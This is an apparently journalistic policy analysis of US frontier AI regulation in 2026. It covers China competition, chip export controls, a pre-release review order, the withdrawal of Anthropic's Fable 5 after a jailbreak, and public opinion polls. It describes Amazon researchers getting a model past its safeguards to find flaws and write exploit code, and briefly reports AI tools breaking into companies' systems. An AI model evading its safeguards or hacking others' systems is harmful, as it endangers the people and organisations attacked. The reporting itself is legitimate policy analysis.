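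The assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their pace is probably too pessimistic. American companies and the White House accuse them of distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. A Chinese company cannot distil an American model until it has access to it, so delaying the model's release may slow Chinese companies too.

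Reviews would set American companies back further if they overran, if officials demanded changes, or if a company badly needed the revenue from one model to pay for the next. A cap on computing power or a long pause would set them back far more than a review. Competition with China is almost no reason to oppose rules that do not delay frontier models, such as protections for children who use chatbots.

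### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI releases more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. That covers most general-purpose chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. The Financial Times reported that year that officials questioned the models directly and that approval could take months. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

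Much of this is censorship. The measures tell companies to uphold "core socialist values", and the 31 risks mostly concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. None specifically covers hacking or biological weapons, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the ways that worry American security officials. The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. In 2025 Chinese officials published a framework that discusses weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

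Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while needing official approval to launch a chatbot, so it is hard to believe that any check before release would lose America the race, even though China might well refuse to copy an American safety review. A government that can stop a launch for political reasons could also stop one for safety reasons if it thought the danger threatened its own rule. Senators disagreed in September about whether China would show such restraint. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, while Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that Beijing would let AI agents operate without restraint (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

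### When it pays to regulate alone

Whether losing the lead would be worse than the harms that rules prevent is partly a question of values, but a simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each country either regulates its frontier developers or does not. A country gains 2 points by getting ahead and loses 4 by falling behind. For each country that does not regulate, both countries lose 1 point to accidents and misuse. Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

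| Harm at home: 1 point | China regulates | China does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| US regulates | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| US does not regulate | +1, −5 | −2, −2 |

The United States does better by not regulating AI, whatever China does. If China regulates, America's payoff is 1 without rules and 0 with them. If China doesn't, America's payoff is −2 without rules and −5 with them. China faces the same payoffs, so neither country regulates and both get −2, although both would get 0 if they both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that regulates alone gets the worst payoff, and an agreement to regulate would be unstable because each side would gain by breaking it.

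Now suppose that unregulated AI does more damage in the country that builds it, 3 points instead of 1.

| Harm at home: 3 points | China regulates | China does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| US regulates | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| US does not regulate | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If China doesn't regulate, America still does worse by regulating (−5) than by not regulating (−4). But each country now does best by regulating if the other does, so both will keep regulating as long as each is confident that the other is doing the same. If the harm at home rises to 5 points, America should regulate even if China never does, because it would get −5 rather than −6.

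All of this assumes that a country loses the lead if it regulates alone. A country would not lose the lead by requiring a review that overlaps with a company's own testing. In that case, America would do better to regulate alone even with the small harms in the first table, because it would suffer only the 1 point of damage from China's AI instead of 2 points in total.

People who put a high value on America's lead over China have a serious case. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so even a short lead could become a large economic or military advantage. A lead also gives defenders time. Users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so once a Chinese company releases one that can hack on its own, criminals everywhere will have it. If America's best models can do this six months earlier, banks and utilities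 can use those months to find and fix their weaknesses. But they need to know what the new models can do, which they would learn from a pre-release review. A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from an American model that goes wrong.

Restraint by both countries would probably require an agreement that each could verify, and no treaty limits frontier AI in either country. Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, both governments endorsed a declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI, AFP reported. The declaration was not binding, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

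Inspectors checking an agreement would probably start with chips, because chips are physical objects that can be counted. So far the United States has struggled to track the chips its own companies sell.

### Selling chips to China

If delaying an American model by 30 days endangers the country's lead, so does anything that speeds up a Chinese model. Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said in July that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Running the model also takes advanced chips, almost all of which come from American companies.

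Yet on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the deal.

The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. Officials, who had previously refused licences by default, would now consider each application on its merits. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Buyers had to show that they would keep the chips away from the military. The government would receive 25% of the value of each sale. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government would collect the money as an import tariff when the chips,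 made mostly in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing.

Many Republicans in Congress disliked the deal. A few days before the announcement, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and a Democrat had proposed a 30-month freeze on such sales. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI Overwatch Act to let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, despite public criticism from Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks.

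The administration responds that the United States and China are also competing for customers. When the government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should become hooked on American technology. Sacks added that every sale by Nvidia takes revenue from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, which would otherwise spend the money on catching up. As long as China relies on American chips, Washington can also threaten to cut off the supply.

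This strategy is reasonable for winning market share, but it does not fit well with the case against regulation, which is about who has the most capable models. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If banned chips in Thailand helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, as the White House believes, then licensed H200s would help Chinese developers too. The administration cannot easily accept this risk for the sake of sales and also argue that a month's review is too dangerous.

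Chinese officials limited the effect at first by discouraging companies from buying the H200, and in late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had yet to earn any revenue from the licensed sales. This reduced the help to Chinese developers, but the sales also did little to keep those developers dependent on Nvidia or to take business from Huawei.

Meanwhile, chips were reaching China without licences. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that investigators suspect of being a front for Chinese buyers. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which needed no licence because the buyer was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell"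 list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it.

On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened its controls on AI chips. Exporters now need a licence to send them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Chinese companies may no longer rent large quantities of the chips they are forbidden to buy, which had been a simple way around the controls. The administration also restored Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese front companies from getting TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips for them.

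Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee on 3 December. He acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said that America must win the AI race. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. McGuire thinks the most important question was how many chips had reached China, and Huang did not answer it. Without that number, nobody can work out how much of China's recent progress came from smuggled chips.

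Senators from both parties attacked Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the administration as well as Nvidia, and Ricketts wanted to subpoena the company's board. Trump had supported Huang, who briefly lost his job in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang testified that Trump had called him twice during that time and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

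McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures on export controls before the end of the year. By his account, the AI Overwatch Act would now write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so Trump could not allow those sales as he did with the H200. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and ban exports of a type, made by the Dutch company ASML, that Chinese chipmakers depend on. Rivalry with China may soon lead a Republican Congress to restrict Nvidia, one of the largest AI companies, even though supporters of the light-touch policy cite that rivalry as a reason to leave such companies alone.

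## Government review of new models: the June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. Such a model can help a bank find weaknesses in its software or help a criminal find them first. Federal officials had tested some models under voluntary agreements for nearly two years, and now wanted a regular way to examine the most dangerous ones before release. By mid-June Trump had signed an order for a voluntary review, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two newer models.

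### The argument over the order in May

A draft order from May would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before its developer released it to selected partners. Some officials likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so the comparison implied that models would need government approval. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, rejected the idea. The comparison also didn't fit the draft, which disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

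Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser, and from other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June, with no public ceremony, he signed a new version that cut the review from 90 days to 30. The lowest estimates put the American lead over China at about three months, so a 90-day review could have used up nearly all of it if none of the review overlapped with a company's own testing.

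### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections:

- **Section 1** sets out the purpose. Trump credits the industry's growth partly to his removal of Biden's rules, then accepts that advanced models raise new national security questions.
- **Section 2** deals with defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
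- **Section 3** creates the review. Officials had 60 days to design secret tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models qualify. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.
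- **Section 4** tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.
- **Section 5** leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to sue over the order.

The review is narrower than Biden's reporting rules, which also applied to models that could help make biological weapons. Trump's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was highly capable in virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

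Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public may wait longer than 30 days. For example, if a company gave officials a model on 1 March, gave it to partners on 31 March and launched it on 21 April, the public would get it 51 days after the government did.

The order has the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the review. They only have to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, the government's main centre for testing AI models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead, because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent. The NSA knows more about attacking computers, and secret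 tests are harder for developers to prepare for, but those are reasons to keep the test questions secret, and CAISI already uses some private tests.

The order's disclaimer on licensing is weaker than many summaries suggest. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" should be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release. Agencies could still require a licence where another law already allowed it, and one agency did so ten days later.

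### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who found a way slightly past them would still be unlikely to get anything dangerous.

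At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

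Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had not explained the danger in any detail. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. On 30 June, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers had essentially asked the model to read a body of code and fix whatever was wrong with it.

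Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the withdrawal kept almost no capability from criminals, who could have used a different model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Still, the tests involved specific, named models and tasks, so Amazon or the government could have contradicted the results. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

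The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities. An official who hears of a hole in the safeguards cannot know at first how big it is. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts investigated, but it does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which only approved defenders could use. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that withdrawing Mythos 5 weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

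Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department can send a letter like Lutnick's without their approval.

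Some critics suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The company had sought limits on how the military could use its models, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened of the model and thought they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The weakness of the technical case for withdrawal makes this more plausible. However, the administration also held back an OpenAI model two weeks later, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. It may help explain why officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution but made only a request to OpenAI.

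### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. It had never sent one nearly as broad as this.

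He cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department demand a licence if an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that a model with strong hacking skills could interest those services. But the licence requirement applied to every foreigner in the world, including customers in Canada, and the lawyers know of no precedent for using the regulation that broadly.

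It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, an American company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, while the source code and weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone does not release a technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software in much the same way. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

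The department's best reply is probably that distillation lets foreign companies copy a model from its answers, so access does give away some of the technology. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to something like its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make access to a model a deemed export.

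Biden's last AI export rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation". So a year later, Lutnick had no published control on AI models to rely on.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which resolved the company's immediate complaint but did not settle whether the directive was lawful. Some members of Congress had already raised questions in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which described the directive as a significant new use of export powers that could affect the whole industry.

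### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had to make concessions in return. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work. It also agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

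Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company will give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also supply staff and computing power for the government's tests and send officials its misuse reports before publishing them.

Anthropic had released its models lawfully on 9 June, but it could sell them again on 1 July only under conditions, some of which covered models it had not yet built. Lutnick described the process much as a licensing official would, writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

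Anthropic and its partners have since begun work on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's method would have scored close to zero on the first measure, though it took little effort to use. If the government had published such a scale before June, companies would have had some idea which flaws could lead it to withdraw a model.

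### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to launch for everyone that day. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

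Lutnick had issued no order against GPT-5.6 and, as far as is publicly known, nobody had reported a flaw in its safeguards. OpenAI still waited 12 days for permission that it did not formally need.

### The clearinghouse and the August framework

The June order's defence provisions drew less attention. Their main new institution was the clearinghouse, due by 2 July. AI can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If dozens of companies scan the same widely used program, the few engineers who maintain it may receive the same warning dozens of times, mixed with false alarms. According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check which flaws are real and help distribute the repairs to banks, hospitals and utilities. Taking part is voluntary, and Anthropic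 promised on 30 June to do so.

Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished the framework for reviewing models at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Officials presented the framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended.

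According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and want to see models nearly ready for release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX, which develops Elon Musk's AI models, might not.

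During the 30 days, developers have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. The limit on access could make the review much more burdensome for them, because researchers who cannot use the new model may have to put off work on the next one. But a model can do damage before its release. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in that summer, and most proposals for regulating AI do not address companies' internal use of such models.

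American open-weight models are exempt. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai offers a practical reason, which is that the government can easily test a closed model early because its developer controls the weights and release date. But the developer of an open-weight model has the same control until it publishes the weights. After that, nobody can recall the model or restore safeguards that users have removed. If the government can review only some models before release, open-weight models should be among the first because they can't be withdrawn later.

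The exemption has probably done little harm so far, because American open-weight models have been well behind the closed ones. That may soon change. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, which puts it level with the best public models of 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. His index measures general progress, so Ergo may be much worse than Fable 5 at hacking. But an American company can now publish, without any review, a model roughly as capable overall as the one Lutnick withdrew.

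Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models. That would still leave out Chinese models. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

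### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the administration has created a de facto licensing system, first in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and then in the legal publication Lawfare. He accepts that no single step created this system, but argues that the steps together did. Trump set up a voluntary review, and ten days later his administration forced a company to withdraw its models. The next company to launch a major model let officials decide who could have it, and waited for their agreement before releasing it to everyone. The administration then wrote standards that it would not publish. Conner concludes that the president now decides which models reach the public, and when, although Congress never gave him that power.

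The White House denies that it approves models. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. It can also cite the order's disclaimer. The order gives companies the right to refuse the review, and no official has announced a penalty for refusing.

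But Kessler came close to announcing one. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools" to restrict the models of any company that skipped the process in the June order, and that companies now knew it. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

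"De facto licensing" is a fair description for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they have good reason to think they could be forced to withdraw a powerful model if they released it without the government's agreement. The term doesn't fit other developers well, since those who make open-weight models are exempt and those who make weaker closed models probably are too. The threat is also limited because export controls apply only to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked its users' nationality in advance could keep serving its American customers, although it would lose its foreign ones.

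An official licensing system would at least have published criteria, a named decision-maker and a right of appeal. Conner worries about what a president could do without these safeguards. For example, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested go ahead. He offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

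### Why companies find this worse than Biden's rules

Some of the angriest critics had wanted fewer rules. Adam Thierer, an R Street scholar who favours light regulation, said that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. Executives at frontier AI companies had made a similar complaint to Politico.

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's review (2026) |
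|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Report on training, security and safety tests | Nothing on paper, but refusing is risky |
| Which models | More than 10²⁶ training operations, until Commerce found a better measure | Closed models above a secret threshold |
| Main dangers | Several, including biological weapons and hacking | Hacking |
| Government testing | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
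| Delays to release | None | 12 days for GPT-5.6; almost three weeks off the market for Fable 5 |
| Can outsiders read the rules? | Yes | Only the order, not the framework |

The comparison supports Thierer as far as the biggest developers are concerned. Under Biden's order, a company could work out whether it had to report and then choose when to release its model, but in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could do neither. Smaller companies are better off than they would be if the review applied to them, but several do not know whether they are covered. Developers of open-weight models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

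Unpredictable controls may also help China, a charge that supporters of the light-touch policy usually make against regulation in general. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model next time, because nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the bank's own computers. An article in War on the Rocks makes this argument and calls for the kind of permanent regulator that Trump's order disclaims. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes how the withdrawal strengthened other governments' wish for AI that does not depend on America. The administration wants the world to buy American AI, so this is a serious setback by its own standards.

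Few of these critics want the government to do nothing. Even on the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic may support regulation partly out of self-interest, a motive Vance warned of in large companies that ask for safety rules. But it specifically asked that the same published rules apply to every frontier developer, which would protect its competitors too. Kessler disagreed when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked him about the agency's approach, saying that more regulation does not equate to "more national security".

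### What the government still keeps secret

The White House declined to tell Axios why it would not publish the framework, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn what officials fear most. There is much less reason to keep secret the definition of a covered model or how officials choose the trusted partners. Companies cannot volunteer for a process they know nothing about, a concern that people in the industry raised in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

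Attempts to obtain the framework have so far failed. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details. By early September, federal agencies had been sued over it and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was attacking the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

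This makes it hard to judge how the review has worked since August. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. Under its June commitments, Anthropic should have given officials early access to Fable 5.2 if the model significantly advanced abilities that matter to national security. But outsiders don't know the threshold or the tests, so when a model launches without visible delay, they can't tell whether officials found it safe, found problems and had them fixed, or hardly looked at it.

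On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had already told the government. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards, The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

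In this case, voluntary cooperation gave the government time to act before the public knew. But the danger came from the companies' internal models, and under the framework the government asks for models that are almost ready to launch. A developer could make a similar discovery months before that stage, and the June order would not require it to tell anyone.

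## What Americans think about AI, jobs and regulation

Most Americans, including many Republicans, want stricter rules on AI than Trump has been willing to make. But few people rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, so politicians can disappoint this majority without losing many votes. Americans also expect AI to destroy jobs. So far researchers have found signs of job losses mainly among young workers in certain occupations, and they disagree about whether AI is the cause.

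### What the polls of 2026 found

Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

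In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Nearly half (47%) wanted companies to slow down development, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

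In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data. All five used random samples and found more people negative about AI than positive. The margin depended on the answers offered. The Pew Research Center, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited, found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, far more people called AI "extremely bad" for society (17%) than "extremely good" (2%).

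Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because their answers can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and found 3%.

### What has changed since 2024

Americans as a whole are hardly more worried about AI than they were in 2024. The big increase in Pew's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. The figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which use surveys of 3,488 adults in June 2026 and 5,119 in February.

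| Share of US adults | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 39% | 55% |
| The same, ages 65 and over | 59% | 59% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% | 71% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| The same, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The same, Democrats | 54% | 74% |

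Gallup (2026) found that young adults are no longer the age group least worried about AI, and that they have become more sceptical, especially about jobs and how businesses use AI.

Republicans are now more confident than Democrats that the government can regulate AI, a reversal from when Biden was president. The change probably has more to do with who is president than with views on regulation, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials but doesn't trust Trump's may want just as much regulation as before.

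Public support for more AI regulation predates the Trump administration. In a 2024 Pew survey described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% were more concerned about too little regulation and 21% about too much. In 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

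### How the question changes the answer

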